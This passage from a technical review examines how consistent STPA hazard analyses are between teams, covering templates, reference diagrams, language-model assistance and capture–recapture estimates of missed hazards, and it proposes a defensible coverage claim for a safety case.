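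Pasman and Rogers rank hazard identification and scenario definition, along with failure rate data, as the most serious problems in risk assessment. They consider a complete set of scenarios hard to achieve, and harder to guarantee, because so many things can go wrong in a plant. They expect a systems approach and more use of computers to help, and STPA's developers make broadly the same argument. However, Pasman and Rogers do not test whether such an approach makes different analysts agree.

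They also describe a scale that Rae and colleagues developed in 2014 for judging the quality of these assessments. The lowest level, "unrepeatable", is for assessments whose records are too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct them. The nuclear and aviation exercises have a similar problem as evidence of consistency. The teams may have agreed very well, but nobody outside them can check without seeing what they wrote.

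### How STPA compares with the older methods

Nobody yet knows whether STPA gives more or less consistent results than HAZOP. When the two contractors used HAZOP and checklists on a real project, their results had a Jaccard index of 0.39 halfway through and 0.76 at the end. STPA has no equivalent figure. The closest is the 65 per cent overlap between two analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster that used STPA's underlying accident model, but the analysts already knew what had gone wrong.

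The fixed format of UCAs should make them more alike than the contractors' entries, where one list had "Human error" and the other had an entry on technical manuals. But STPA results could vary more than HAZOP results because STPA teams draw their own control structures, while a HAZOP team starts from an existing design.

None of the exercises has separated disagreement between methods from disagreement between people. A direct comparison that did so would need several teams for each method, all working on the same system.

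The defence project suggests a cheaper way to get a first figure for agreement between STPA analysts. If a customer asks two companies competing for a contract to each do an STPA, it gets two independent analyses that it has already paid for. The companies would probably propose different designs, as the two defence contractors did, so their analyses would differ for that reason too. An auditor would have to note which mismatches came from the designs and which from the analysts, and compare the control structures and loss scenarios as well as the hazards.

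## Rules, reference models and software that make analyses more alike

Researchers have put more effort into making STPA analyses more alike than into measuring how alike they are. Most of their remedies settle in advance something analysts would otherwise decide for themselves, so each helps mainly at one step. Some newer work gives part of the analysis to a language model.

### Listing the contexts

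The row-by-row procedure in Thomas's dissertation constrains the third step, the search for unsafe control actions (UCAs). It treats the context of each UCA as a set of variables with values, such as "train motion: stopped".

This format already makes entries easier to compare. In one of Thomas's examples, a robotic arm on a space station captures a visiting vehicle "too early". Two analysts could both write that and mean different things. In the stricter format, the entry is that the arm captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on, so a reader can check whether a second analyst's list has the same entry.

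Once the analysts have listed the commands, variables and values, software can combine every command with every context, once for giving the command and once for withholding it. For the train door, with its four two-valued variables, that makes:

> 4 commands × 2 types × 2⁴ contexts = 128 candidate UCAs

The analysts then remove the candidates that cannot lead to a hazard. Thomas calls this trimming because the team never has to add entries. Two teams that start from the same lists therefore get the same 128 candidates. They can differ only in which ones they remove and in their answers about timing, which they consider separately.

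Thomas works through the command to open the doors, but the procedure is the same for closing them. Whether the train is at a platform doesn't affect the hazards of closing the doors, which leaves three variables and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. The table below is filled in one reasonable way.

| Doorway | Emergency | Train | Is it hazardous to give the close command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in it | No | Stopped | Yes, the doors close on the person |
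| Person in it | No | Moving | Yes, the doors close on the person |
| Person in it | Yes | Stopped | Yes, the doors close on the person |
| Person in it | Yes | Moving | Yes, the doors close on the person |
| Clear | No | Stopped | No |
| Clear | No | Moving | No |
| Clear | Yes | Stopped | Yes, passengers cannot get out |
| Clear | Yes | Moving | Debatable |

The first four rows merge into one because closing the door with a person in the doorway is hazardous whatever else is happening. The two rows with a clear doorway and no emergency also merge, so four rows remain, with either two or three UCAs.

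The number of UCAs depends on the last row. One analyst may say that closing the doors traps people in a burning carriage, and another that people shouldn't jump from a moving train. Two teams that disagree here still agree on seven of the eight rows, but they share only two of three UCAs, a Jaccard index of 0.67. The procedure doesn't resolve the disagreement, but it does make both teams consider the question. Thomas meets the same conflict with the open command and suggests changes outside the door controller, such as letting passengers escape into the next carriage and having the train brake.

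A difference in the variables affects the results more. A team that doesn't think of emergencies gets a table with four rows, fills in each one correctly and finds only one UCA. Its table looks as complete as the one with eight rows. If a team adds a third value for the doorway, to cover a thin object such as a bag strap, it gets 12 rows and may find a danger that the 8-row table doesn't show.

Thomas suggests deriving the variables from the hazards, which gives analysts some help in choosing them. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited area of the patient. This hazard contains two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the area it must not hit. The first depends on where the beam is pointing and where the patient is, which depends on the position of the table and the patient's position on it. Two analysts who work down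 from the same hazard in this way should end up with similar variables, at least at the higher levels.

The tables also help someone comparing two analyses see whether a mismatch is a disagreement or an oversight. A full table includes the contexts that the team judged safe, and Thomas recommends writing down the reason for each verdict. In an ordinary list of UCAs, a missing entry could mean that the team judged the command safe or that it never considered the matter.

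His nuclear example shows how much an analyst could miss with an informal list. The command closes a valve on the main steam line, and the context has four variables: whether a steam generator tube has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam line leaks, and whether other systems can provide enough cooling. In seven of the 16 contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. Without a table, an analyst might list only one of the two, and a colleague might list the other.

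Analysts can make mistakes when they fill in tables by hand. The published table for leaving the valve open lists one combination twice and omits another. The error is harmless because the accompanying text makes clear which row Thomas meant, but using software would have prevented it. The number of rows also doubles with every new two-valued variable, and Thomas calls the procedure a "brute-force" approach that can take a long time.

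The procedure exposed gaps in older tables, which suggests that it makes analyses more complete, and more complete analyses will often overlap more. Thomas did not test for this overlap by giving two analysts the same system.

### Starting from a reference diagram

A shared table doesn't help if one team's diagram has a controller that the other team's lacks. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* provides a reference control structure for the second step, which analysts adapt to their own system.

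The paper concerns systems in which one piece of software adjusts another while it runs. For example, an underwater vehicle might slow down when one of its sensors degrades. The reference diagram divides such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which makes the changes. The managing part contains four controllers: a monitor that collects data, an analyser that works out the options, a planner that picks one and an executor that applies it. All four share a store of knowledge, which serves as their process model.

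The analysts build the diagram in seven steps. They start with one box for the managing part and one for the managed part, then fill in the managed part and add outside influences. Next they add at least one link through which the managing part observes the managed part and at least one through which it changes it. In the last three steps, they add the four controllers, the knowledge store and anything that can change the system's goals, such as a human supervisor. Two analysts who follow these steps are unlikely to disagree about whether to include a controller such as the planner.

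The paper also sets a minimum list of things to consider in the third and fourth steps, which it calls analysis obligations. These depend on the type of adaptation:

- Type 0 does not affect safety functions, so the analyst mainly checks whether the monitoring or adjusting equipment could interfere with them.
- Type I chooses from a list of settings that are safe in all conditions. The analyst asks whether the software could choose or apply a setting that is not on the list.
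- Type II also chooses from a list, but each setting is safe only in certain conditions. The analyst also asks whether the software's information about those conditions could be late, wrong or missing.
- Type III has no list of settings known to be safe in advance. The analyst also asks whether the system could be late in switching to a safe fallback, or fail to do so.

This classification gives analysts a new point on which to differ. The paper treats a simple water heater as Type II because its settings are safe only under certain conditions. It finds eight UCAs, including one in which the monitor is late in updating its record of the water flowing in, which could make the water too hot. An analyst who believed that every setting was safe in all conditions would class the heater as Type I. The obligations would then not prompt the analyst to ask about late information, although STPA's ordinary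 timing question might still do so.

The paper applies the method to the water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle.

| System | Hazards | UCAs | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Wireless sensor network | 2 | 29 | 33 |
| Underwater vehicle | 3 | 45 | 60 |

There are few loss scenarios because the analysts chose only one or two for each UCA, as there were too many possible combinations to write out. This is practical, but would make it hard for two teams to agree. Suppose a UCA has ten credible scenarios and each team picks two at random. On average they would share 0.4 scenarios out of 3.6 distinct ones, a Jaccard index of about 0.11, even if both teams would have accepted all ten.

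The argument that the method improves agreement rests on the authors' own experience. They found that the modelling steps helped them organise their thinking and often sent them back to the source documents to check details, and that the obligations reminded them of points they might have missed. Other analysts could plausibly benefit in the same way. However, the authors have not run the multi-analyst experiment they outline, and they accept that different people might still produce "widely different results".

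The reference diagram also fits only systems built on this monitor-to-executor pattern. It gives little guidance on the managed part, where the analyst still decides how many controllers to draw and whether to include sensors. An analyst studying the train door could follow the diagram and still leave out the driver.

### Templates for loss scenarios

The fourth step has the least structure, and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, tries to give it the kind of fixed format that UCAs already have. The analyst first writes four broad scenarios for each UCA, one for each part of the control loop where something could go wrong. For the UCA in which the door controller gives the open command while the train is moving, they would be:

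| Part of the loop | Broad scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | Feedback correctly shows that the train is moving, but the controller gives the open command anyway |
| Feedback | The train is moving, but the feedback to the controller does not show it |
| Path to the doors | The controller does not give the open command, but the door motor receives one |
| Doors | The motor receives no open command, but the doors open anyway |

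Each of the four types of UCA has its own version of these four sentences, which makes 16 templates. The wording comes almost entirely from the UCA, so two teams with the same UCA should write the same four scenarios.

The teams then look for ways to prevent each broad scenario. If they find none, they break the scenario down into specific causes, both those in which something breaks and those in which everything works as specified. Thomas gives prompts for this stage. Those for the controller, which again end with "Etc.", cover its responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs about the world, interpretation of signals, operating modes and other inputs.

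A template helps analysts find the general form of a scenario, but they need knowledge of the system to fill in the details. Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its loss fits the feedback scenario because the spacecraft was in the air and the touchdown signal did not show it. Any team using the template would have written that down, but to identify the false signals, someone had to know how the legs behaved as they unfolded. Thomas says that such answers may have to come from specialists in the system, so two teams with different specialists could fill in the same template differently.

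The slides list "improved consistency and repeatability" among the advantages observed, along with less dependence on who does the analysis, but give no figures for either. Thomas also reports that people have tested the approach for eight years, in fields from spacecraft to software, and that in every case it found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. That would be a good reason to use it, but it is not evidence that different analysts get the same results. Thomas acknowledges two disadvantages, which are that the approach has more rules and takes longer to teach.

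An experiment on these templates would have to score the broad scenarios separately from the specific causes. Suppose two teams start from the same UCA, write the same four broad scenarios, and then list 12 specific causes each, of which four match. The Jaccard index for the specific causes is 4/20, or 0.20. If the researchers also count the broad scenarios, it rises to 8/24, or 0.33, even though the teams agree on no more causes.

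Harrington's 2025 MIT master's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, discusses the analyst's training as one source of disagreement in this step. Harrington cites research showing that being human does not qualify engineers to spot design flaws involving people, though they often assume it does. Human factors specialists are also scarce. Only 15 universities in the United States have an undergraduate human factors programme registered with the field's professional society.

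Her remedy is a set of more detailed scenario templates, based on research into human behaviour, which extend earlier work on operators to managers and organisations. For example, a hospital might install a records system that passed its usability tests, but its managers might then approve the wrong menu of laboratory tests. An engineer without training in human factors might blame the doctor who ordered the wrong test, while a template about managers' decisions would prompt the engineer to examine how the menu was approved.

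If the templates work as intended, they should narrow the gap between teams with and without a human factors specialist. Harrington demonstrates them on the US system for managing safety data from over-the-counter laboratory tests. But she designed the templates herself and has a degree in engineering psychology, so her use of them cannot show what an untrained engineer would get. A fair test would be to give the same UCAs to engineers with and without the templates and check whose scenarios came closer to a specialist's.

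### Language models as assistants and analysts

Software can also suggest the content of an analysis. In the early experiments, researchers brainstormed with language models as an engineer might with a colleague. Diemert and Weber, who also wrote the paper on self-adaptive systems, asked ChatGPT about three versions of a water heater in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023). The versions ranged from a single heating loop to a system with valves and a heat exchanger.

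They built their questions from a template that combined each command with a way it could go wrong and a dangerous event. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could make the outgoing water hotter than 90 °C. They asked 78 questions and classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

Of the 78 answers, 50 (64 per cent) contained something useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 17 per cent for the next and 36 per cent for the most complex. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. In a study from the same period, Qi and colleagues also varied the complexity of the control structures they gave ChatGPT. According to a later paper, they concluded that the results were unreliable without human intervention.

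In the water heater experiment, Diemert and Weber recorded ChatGPT's first answer to each question and never asked it to answer again, so their results don't show whether it would have given the same answer twice. Their Cohen's kappa for sorting the words was 0.89, which is high, but they calculated it after discussing their differences, so it overstates how far they agreed when working separately.

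The later paper, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gives the model a larger share of the work. People still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model, GPT-4o, receives an image of the diagram and writes a requested number of UCAs or loss scenarios, and an engineer removes the bad ones. The researchers tried this on the aircraft braking example from the STPA handbook, asking for 50 of each. Reviewers familiar with STPA marked 39 of the 50 UCAs and 49 of the 50 scenarios as correct and useful.

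The score for scenarios is too high. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. The model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to these hazards, including one in which a satellite communication error prevents data collection. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful for an analysis of aircraft brakes, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54 per cent) are correct and useful.

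The researchers warn that GPT-4o's training data may have included the handbook's examples. They report no repeated runs, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Any two runs would have produced lists of the same length, because the prompt asked for 50 UCAs.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) offers less formal evidence. It used a language model to work through a checklist of ways in which a command can be unsafe, for a system that uses machine learning. The paper reports that the model was effective at exploring problems systematically. This is an impression, not a measurement, though software is probably less likely than a tired engineer to skip a line of a checklist.

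Tetteh and colleagues did repeat their runs. They had five language models carry out STPAs of three systems: a car's automatic emergency brakes, a drug infusion pump and a drone that lands itself. To limit random variation, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly each word is chosen, to zero. They also fixed the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, then reran four of the models with two other seeds.

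Each model produced a fairly consistent number of UCAs. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation was no more than 12 per cent of the mean. The researchers describe one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as exactly reproducible.

The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Two lists of those lengths can have a Jaccard index of at most 45/183, or 0.25, even if the longer list contains every entry in the shorter one. The longer list might be more thorough, or it might split the same dangers into finer entries. All five models were already old when the paper appeared in July 2026, and newer ones might differ less or more.

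A stable count is weak evidence that the content is stable, because a model could list 100 UCAs on each of two runs without the two lists having any in common. Stable content can also be wrong, since a model could omit the same case on every run, such as what happens when the driver takes a door out of service.

Showing that a model's analysis is correct requires comparing it with something outside the model, such as accidents it could not have read about or analyses by several human teams. Using several teams would also show how far people agree with each other. That figure is not yet available for STPA, so there is no standard for judging the models.

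Companies could still reduce disagreement by all using the same model with the same settings. To agree more on UCAs, they would also need to give it the same control structure. But their matching reports would then in effect come from one analyst, so each would be a poor check on the others.

### When every team uses the same template

The main objection to all these remedies is that a shared template can make every team miss the same thing. According to Thomas, for example, early applications of STPA did not include the question of whether a command might last too long. The developers added it in 2011, after his row-by-row procedure turned up UCAs nobody had found before. Until then, analysts who followed the standard prompts could have agreed completely and still had no reason to ask whether, say, a pump might run for too long.

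Defenders of templates can reply that a template sets a minimum and analysts are free to search beyond it. The obligations in the paper on self-adaptive systems are meant as such a minimum and do not stop an analyst from considering anything else. A team that uses the reference diagram can still add a controller that isn't on it. Teams without a shared minimum also miss things, and may miss basic ones.

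The reply is right in principle, but it depends on people continuing to search after they fill in the form. A team with a deadline and a completed table of 128 candidates may well think it has finished. Reviewers can make this worse if they check only that every row has an answer.

A team could spend its first session listing dangers without a template, then use the template to catch what it missed. The team could mark in its report which entries came from each stage, so that anyone comparing two teams could score them separately. High agreement on the template entries would show that both teams applied the rules in the same way, while agreement on the entries from the first session would show how far their own ideas overlapped.

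Two teams could also use different templates on purpose. Thomas's procedure revealed the missing question about duration because it took a different approach and treated "stop opening the doors" as a separate command. If one team works from a table of contexts and the other from a reference diagram, their reports will probably agree less than if both used the same template, but the teams are less likely to miss the same thing.

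## What disagreement between teams implies for a coverage claim

If a second team's STPA lists dangers that the first team's does not, a safety case that relies on the first analysis may be wrong or may need no change, depending on what its author claimed.

### Three claims that sound alike

An author who writes that an STPA was "complete" could mean any of the following:

- The team examined every command in its control structure for every type of unsafe control action (UCA).
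- The analysis found everything that another method had found.
- The analysis found all the hazards of the system.

A team can prove that it examined its whole control structure by showing the filled-in table. In the earlier train door example, Team A drew only the door controller and had six cells to examine, while Team B also drew the driver and had fifteen. Team A can still truthfully say that it examined every cell in its table. This would also be true if both teams had used the same diagram and Team B had found a UCA in a cell where Team A recorded none. Team A may have judged that cell wrongly, but it would still have examined it.

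Leveson and Thomas report that, in many evaluations, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods did. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, made the same kind of comparison for a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. If the main cooling of the spent fuel pool fails, operators use this system to replace the water that boils away. The plant's existing risk model included an FMEA listing 40 ways that 27 components could fail, plus four operator errors from a separate human reliability analysis. The STPA identified all 40 failures and produced scenarios similar to the four operator errors, in more detail.

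This is a good result, but it partly reflects how Koivisto chose to write his scenarios. He notes that an analyst can word them to identify single faulty devices, which makes them easy to match with an FMEA. He also found that the number of scenarios depends greatly on how far the analyst merges similar causes. An analyst who wrote "a valve does not open" once for several valves might have understood the system just as well but matched fewer of the 40 entries. Koivisto does not say whether he had seen the existing risk model before he wrote his scenarios.

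If a second analyst repeated Koivisto's study and found only 36 of the 40 failures, Koivisto's analysis would still have found all 40, but it would no longer be true that STPA finds what an FMEA finds regardless of who uses it. The same doubt applies to Leveson and Thomas's statement, because each evaluation shows what particular analysts found with STPA. Other analysts might not have done as well in those evaluations, since the STPA analysts reproduced even their own results only weakly to moderately when Hulme and colleagues tested STPA alongside EAST-BL and Net-HARMS.

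Matching an older method is also a limited achievement if that method missed something. Koivisto counted only one loss, the melting of fuel in the pool, and left out other ways of cooling the pool. These limits were sensible for his purpose, but his comparison therefore covers only part of what could go wrong.

The claim that an analysis found all the system's hazards is the one that disagreement can disprove, since a single credible danger that it missed within the agreed scope is enough. It is therefore a mistake for a safety case to treat a full table as proof that the team found everything. Koivisto, for example, marks the cell for giving the command to connect a water source as "not applicable", because connecting the right source is harmless, and lists the danger of connecting the wrong source under timing and order. An analyst who stopped at "not applicable" would have missed that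 danger and still had an equally full table.

### Estimating what both teams missed

An author who wants to claim 95 per cent coverage needs to estimate how many hazards exist, including those nobody listed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the population. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called *capture–recapture*, to the hazard lists of the two British defence contractors.

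Suppose one team lists 20 loss scenarios, another lists 25, and ten are on both lists. The second team found ten of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of what there is to find. If its 25 scenarios are half of the total, the total is 50:

> Estimated total = (first list × second list)/scenarios on both = (20 × 25)/10 = 50

The first team found 40 per cent of the estimated total and the second found 50 per cent. Together they found 35 different scenarios, or 70 per cent, which leaves an estimated 15 unfound.

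These figures are rough because the lists are short. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives (21 × 26)/11 − 1, or about 49 scenarios in total. The usual margin of error runs from about 34 to 63. The teams have already found 35, so the data are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 28 missing scenarios.

The estimate also depends on which pairs are accepted as matches. Earlier, two people who matched lists of this length agreed on only seven pairs, and at least one of them accepted 13. With seven pairs, the estimated total is 71, of which the teams have found 53 per cent. With 13 pairs, the total is 38, of which they have found 83 per cent. Medical researchers who use the method to count patients have the same difficulty. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, describe how typing errors and wrong details hide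 matches between two lists of people with diabetes, and they treat a missed match like an animal that has lost its tag.

Even with perfect matching, the formula works only under certain conditions:

- Both teams searched the same system for the same kinds of loss.
- Neither team influenced the other, and they had no blind spots in common.
- A team was equally likely to find any of the scenarios, although one team may be better than the other.
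- Every entry describes something that could really happen.

STPA teams easily break the first condition by drawing different control structures. Suppose one team draws the door controller and the driver, and the other draws the door controller and a platform guard. Each finds 15 UCAs, and six of them are the same. The estimate is (15 × 15)/6, or about 38, even if the 24 UCAs they found between them are all that exist. The formula is meant for UCAs that a team looked for and missed, but the second team didn't look for the driver's UCAs because the driver wasn't in its control structure.

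The estimate can also be too low. If Team A draws only the door controller and finds six UCAs, all of which are among Team B's 15, the estimate is (6 × 15)/6 = 15. Team B's list then appears complete, even if both teams forgot the guard. Caseley and colleagues warn that when one list contains everything in the other, the longer list may be perfect, or the shorter one may come from a hasty search that found only the obvious hazards.

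Teams with the same training and handbook tend to find the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Teams that divide the work overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. In an earlier example, one team found the three UCAs that could make passengers fall out of a train, and another found the three that could trap them inside. Together they found all six, but because they had no matches, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

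### Easy and hard scenarios

The most serious problem is that some scenarios are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 loss scenarios. Fifty are easy, and each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other fifty are hard, and the chance is only 5 per cent. The average results for two independent teams would be:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
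| Scenarios that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each team | 30 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| Found by both teams | 18 | 0.1 | 18.1 |
| Found by at least one team | 42 | 4.9 | 46.9 |

The estimated total is (32.5 × 32.5)/18.1, or about 58 scenarios. The teams have really found 47 per cent of the scenarios, but dividing by this estimate gives 80 per cent (46.9/58). Nearly all the matches come from the easy scenarios, so the formula in effect estimates the number of easy scenarios and includes few of the hard ones.

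A third team might not expose the mistake. It would add about six new scenarios on average if there were only 58, all equally easy to find, and about seven if there were 50 easy and 50 hard ones. One more analysis could not distinguish these cases. The difference would show only after several more teams, when new scenarios kept turning up after all 58 should have been found.

High agreement between teams can make this worse. The next table compares three cases, each with 50 scenarios of each kind.

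| Chance of finding an easy scenario | Chance of finding a hard scenario | Jaccard index | Apparent coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.39 | 80% | 47% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.83 | 99% | 55% |

In the last row, the teams agree about almost everything and appear to have missed almost nothing, yet both missed the same 45 of the 100 scenarios. The teams in the first row agree about half as often but found far more of the scenarios. High agreement therefore does not prove that an analysis is complete. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reach a similar conclusion about numerical risk assessments. If teams get very different figures, most of the figures must be wrong, but if the teams agree, they may all be wrong in the same way.

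The percentages in these examples are invented, but real dangers do seem to differ in how easy they are to find. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the paper on the CAST experiment, describes a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams using AcciMap identified factors close to the accident more consistently than organisational ones. According to Caseley and colleagues, Suokas tested HAZOP and other methods in the 1980s and found a case in which the analysts missed more than 40 per cent of one subsystem's hazards. In an STPA, scenarios about managers and maintenance may be harder to find than those about a failed sensor.

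### The estimate in practice

Caseley and colleagues calculated the total number of hazards for the defence project twice, with these results:

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Hazards on either list | 56 | 46 |
| Apparent coverage of both lists together | 83% | 98% |
| Apparent coverage of Contractor 1's list | 67% | 85% |
| Apparent coverage of Contractor 2's list | 49% | 88% |

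At the end, the formula gives an estimate of fewer than one remaining hazard. This estimate is hard to trust because the contractors had the same requirements and safety standard and used similar methods. If none of these led them to consider a hazard, it would probably be missing from both lists.

The estimated total also fell by about 20 during the project. The contractors had probably merged or dropped entries, or the second auditor had matched entries more generously than the first, since the equipment is unlikely to have become so much safer in that time. Either way, the estimate depends on how people word the entries, so a team can change it by rewording its list. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that their final figure depends on an entry on one list rarely matching several on the other.

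Software engineers have more experience with the method, having used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have separately inspected a program or document (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). The first users, at Bell Labs, could not check their estimates because they did not know the true number of faults. An STPA team would be in the same position, but later software researchers had documents with a known number of faults.

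Studies of software inspections mostly confirm that capture-recapture estimates are too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that do not fully hold in software development. They improved the estimates with a correction that includes a factor for experience. A company could perhaps do the same for STPA, but it would need past projects in which it eventually learned how many dangers the analysts had missed. Few companies would pay for four independent STPAs, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method is accurate enough, and that it substantially underestimates the total.

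El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more optimistic. They simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 faults for each of 48 combinations of fault difficulty and inspector ability. They examined how close the estimates were and whether a manager who relied on them would make the right decision about inspecting the document again. Chapman's version did best, leading to the right decision fairly often, and more often than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

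A wrong estimate of the total number of faults can still lead to the right decision. In one example, inspectors find 20 of the 30 faults, but the method estimates that there are only 24. The inspection therefore seems to have found 83 per cent of the faults when it found 67 per cent. If the company requires at least 57 per cent, it is still right to accept the inspection, but if it required 70 per cent, it would accept an inspection it should have rejected.

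Safety cases usually aim for much more than 57 per cent, which leaves less room for this kind of error. Even the lower threshold can fail when most faults are hard to find. In one of El-Emam and Laitenberger's combinations, each inspector has a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 20 hard faults and a 45 per cent chance of finding each of ten easy ones. On average, two inspectors together find about nine of the 30 faults, or 30 per cent. Putting the average results into the simple formula gives a total of about 15 faults, so the inspectors appear to have found 61 per cent.

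For a hazard analysis, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two teams with the same scope appear to have missed 30 per cent of the scenarios, they should keep looking, but even if they appear to have missed only 2 per cent, they may have missed far more. None of the STPA exercises has published the overlap between teams, so outsiders cannot yet calculate even this rough estimate for a real STPA.

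### Whether to combine the lists

A team that discovers extra entries in a second team's analysis will naturally want to add them to its own. Dallat and Salmon's test of Net-HARMS supports doing so. Individual participants' analyses compared poorly with an expert's, but pooling them improved validity significantly, to a level the researchers call high. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been real risks.

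On this evidence, poor agreement between individuals need not be a problem, because each person contributes something the others missed. Rae and colleagues similarly suggest that numerical risk assessments of one system may each contain something useful even if their figures are very different, and that commissioning several from people with different backgrounds could be a cost-effective way to learn about safety.

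*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, the paper on the CAST experiment, comes from the same university as the Net-HARMS study but takes the opposite view of pooling. It argues that combining unreliable analyses increases the number of false alarms as well as correct findings. The paper is about explaining past accidents, and it presents this as an argument, not as a result of the experiment.

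The disagreement is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a system has 100 real scenarios, and each team finds 40 of them at random and adds ten that could never happen. The teams' mistakes are all different. Four teams could combine their lists in two ways:

| | Real scenarios | Mistaken entries | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Everything that any of the four teams listed | 87 | 40 | 69% |
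| Only what at least two teams listed | 52 | 0 | 100% |

The critics are right that pooling the teams' results adds noise. It roughly doubles the number of real scenarios but quadruples the number of mistakes, because the teams find some of the same real scenarios but make different mistakes. Keeping only the entries that two teams agree on removes all the mistakes, but it also removes 35 real scenarios that only one team found.

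For a hazard analysis, combining everything and then reviewing it is usually the better choice. The reviewers must read 127 entries instead of 50, which takes longer, but a missing scenario could leave passengers without a safeguard. The better choice may be different after an accident, when investigators want to pick out the few problems most worth fixing.

The second team is there to find scenarios the original experts missed, so reviewers should not reject a scenario because those experts did not list it. To reject one, a reviewer should have to record why it cannot happen or falls outside the scope.

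Review should also come before any capture–recapture estimate. Suppose two teams list 20 and 25 entries, with ten matches, and reviewers reject five unmatched entries from each list. The estimated total falls from 50 to (15 × 20)/10 = 30. The teams' estimated combined coverage rises from 70 per cent (35 of 50) to 83 per cent (25 of 30), although they have found nothing new.

Dallat and Salmon's result is about the coverage that a group of analysts achieved, so it supports a safety case only if that case combines several analyses. Even then, pooling can't add a scenario that every analyst missed.

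### Different scenarios, same constraint

Someone could defend two STPAs with little overlap by arguing that the scenarios matter less than what designers do about them. If two teams give different reasons why train doors might open between stations, both will conclude that the doors must stay closed there. On this view, the teams agree about safety even though they list different scenarios.

Teams that write different scenarios can still agree on general constraints, almost by definition. Suppose two teams study the Loviisa cooling system and each write ten scenarios in which the field operator does not connect a water source when the pool needs it. Only three scenarios match, which gives a Jaccard index of 3/17, or 0.18. Yet the teams agree perfectly on the constraint, because both get it by inverting the same unsafe control action: the operator must connect a water source when the pool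 needs it. That constraint doesn't tell a designer what to change.

Two of Koivisto's scenarios for this UCA show why the causes matter. In one, a hand-operated valve is stuck closed. In the other, flooding or radiation prevents the operator from reaching the valves. A second valve beside the first would help if the first were stuck, but not if the operator couldn't reach either of them. A team that thought only of the stuck valve could therefore follow the constraint by adding a second valve and still leave the access problem unsolved.

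The defence is stronger when a safeguard works whatever the cause. The Loviisa system can also take water from an external source, for example with fire engine pumps. This could deal with both scenarios, as long as the operators can reach the connection and anything they need to operate it. On a train, a mechanical lock that holds the doors closed above walking speed would work whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a software error or a driver's mistake. If both teams' analyses lead to such a lock, the differences between their scenarios matter little.

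One can test the defence by checking whether the safeguards in Team A's report would prevent each of Team B's unmatched scenarios. Suppose the teams have ten scenarios each, with three matches, and Team A's safeguards would also prevent five of Team B's other seven. Team A's design then deals with eight of Team B's ten scenarios, even though the overlap between the two sets is only 0.18. The designers need to see the remaining two. One should then repeat the check with Team A's scenarios and Team B's safeguards.

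Engineers who know the design should do this check by examining the safeguard itself, not just the wording of the constraint. The result still applies only to scenarios that at least one team wrote down. Two teams can require identical safeguards and both overlook a danger that those safeguards would not prevent.

### A claim that a safety case could defend

A more defensible claim says what the analysts examined, what they found and how far two searches agreed. For the train door, with the figures from the earlier example of two UCA lists, it might read:

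> Two teams with no members in common each carried out an STPA of the door system from the same design documents. They looked for ways it could injure or kill someone during passenger service, including emergencies, but did not consider maintenance work or deliberate attack. Each team drew its own control structure, and both included the door controller, the driver and the platform staff. The teams listed 35 different unsafe control actions, ten of which were on both lists. Independent reviewers accepted 32 as credible and rejected three, each listed by only one team. The design has a tested safeguard against each of the 32. The overlap suggests that both teams missed about a dozen others, and the true number could be considerably higher. We therefore do not claim that the analysis found every unsafe control action.

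The "dozen" is the estimate after removing the rejected entries, one from the first list and two from the second. The estimated total is then (19 × 23)/10, or about 44, which is 12 more than the 32 the reviewers accepted.

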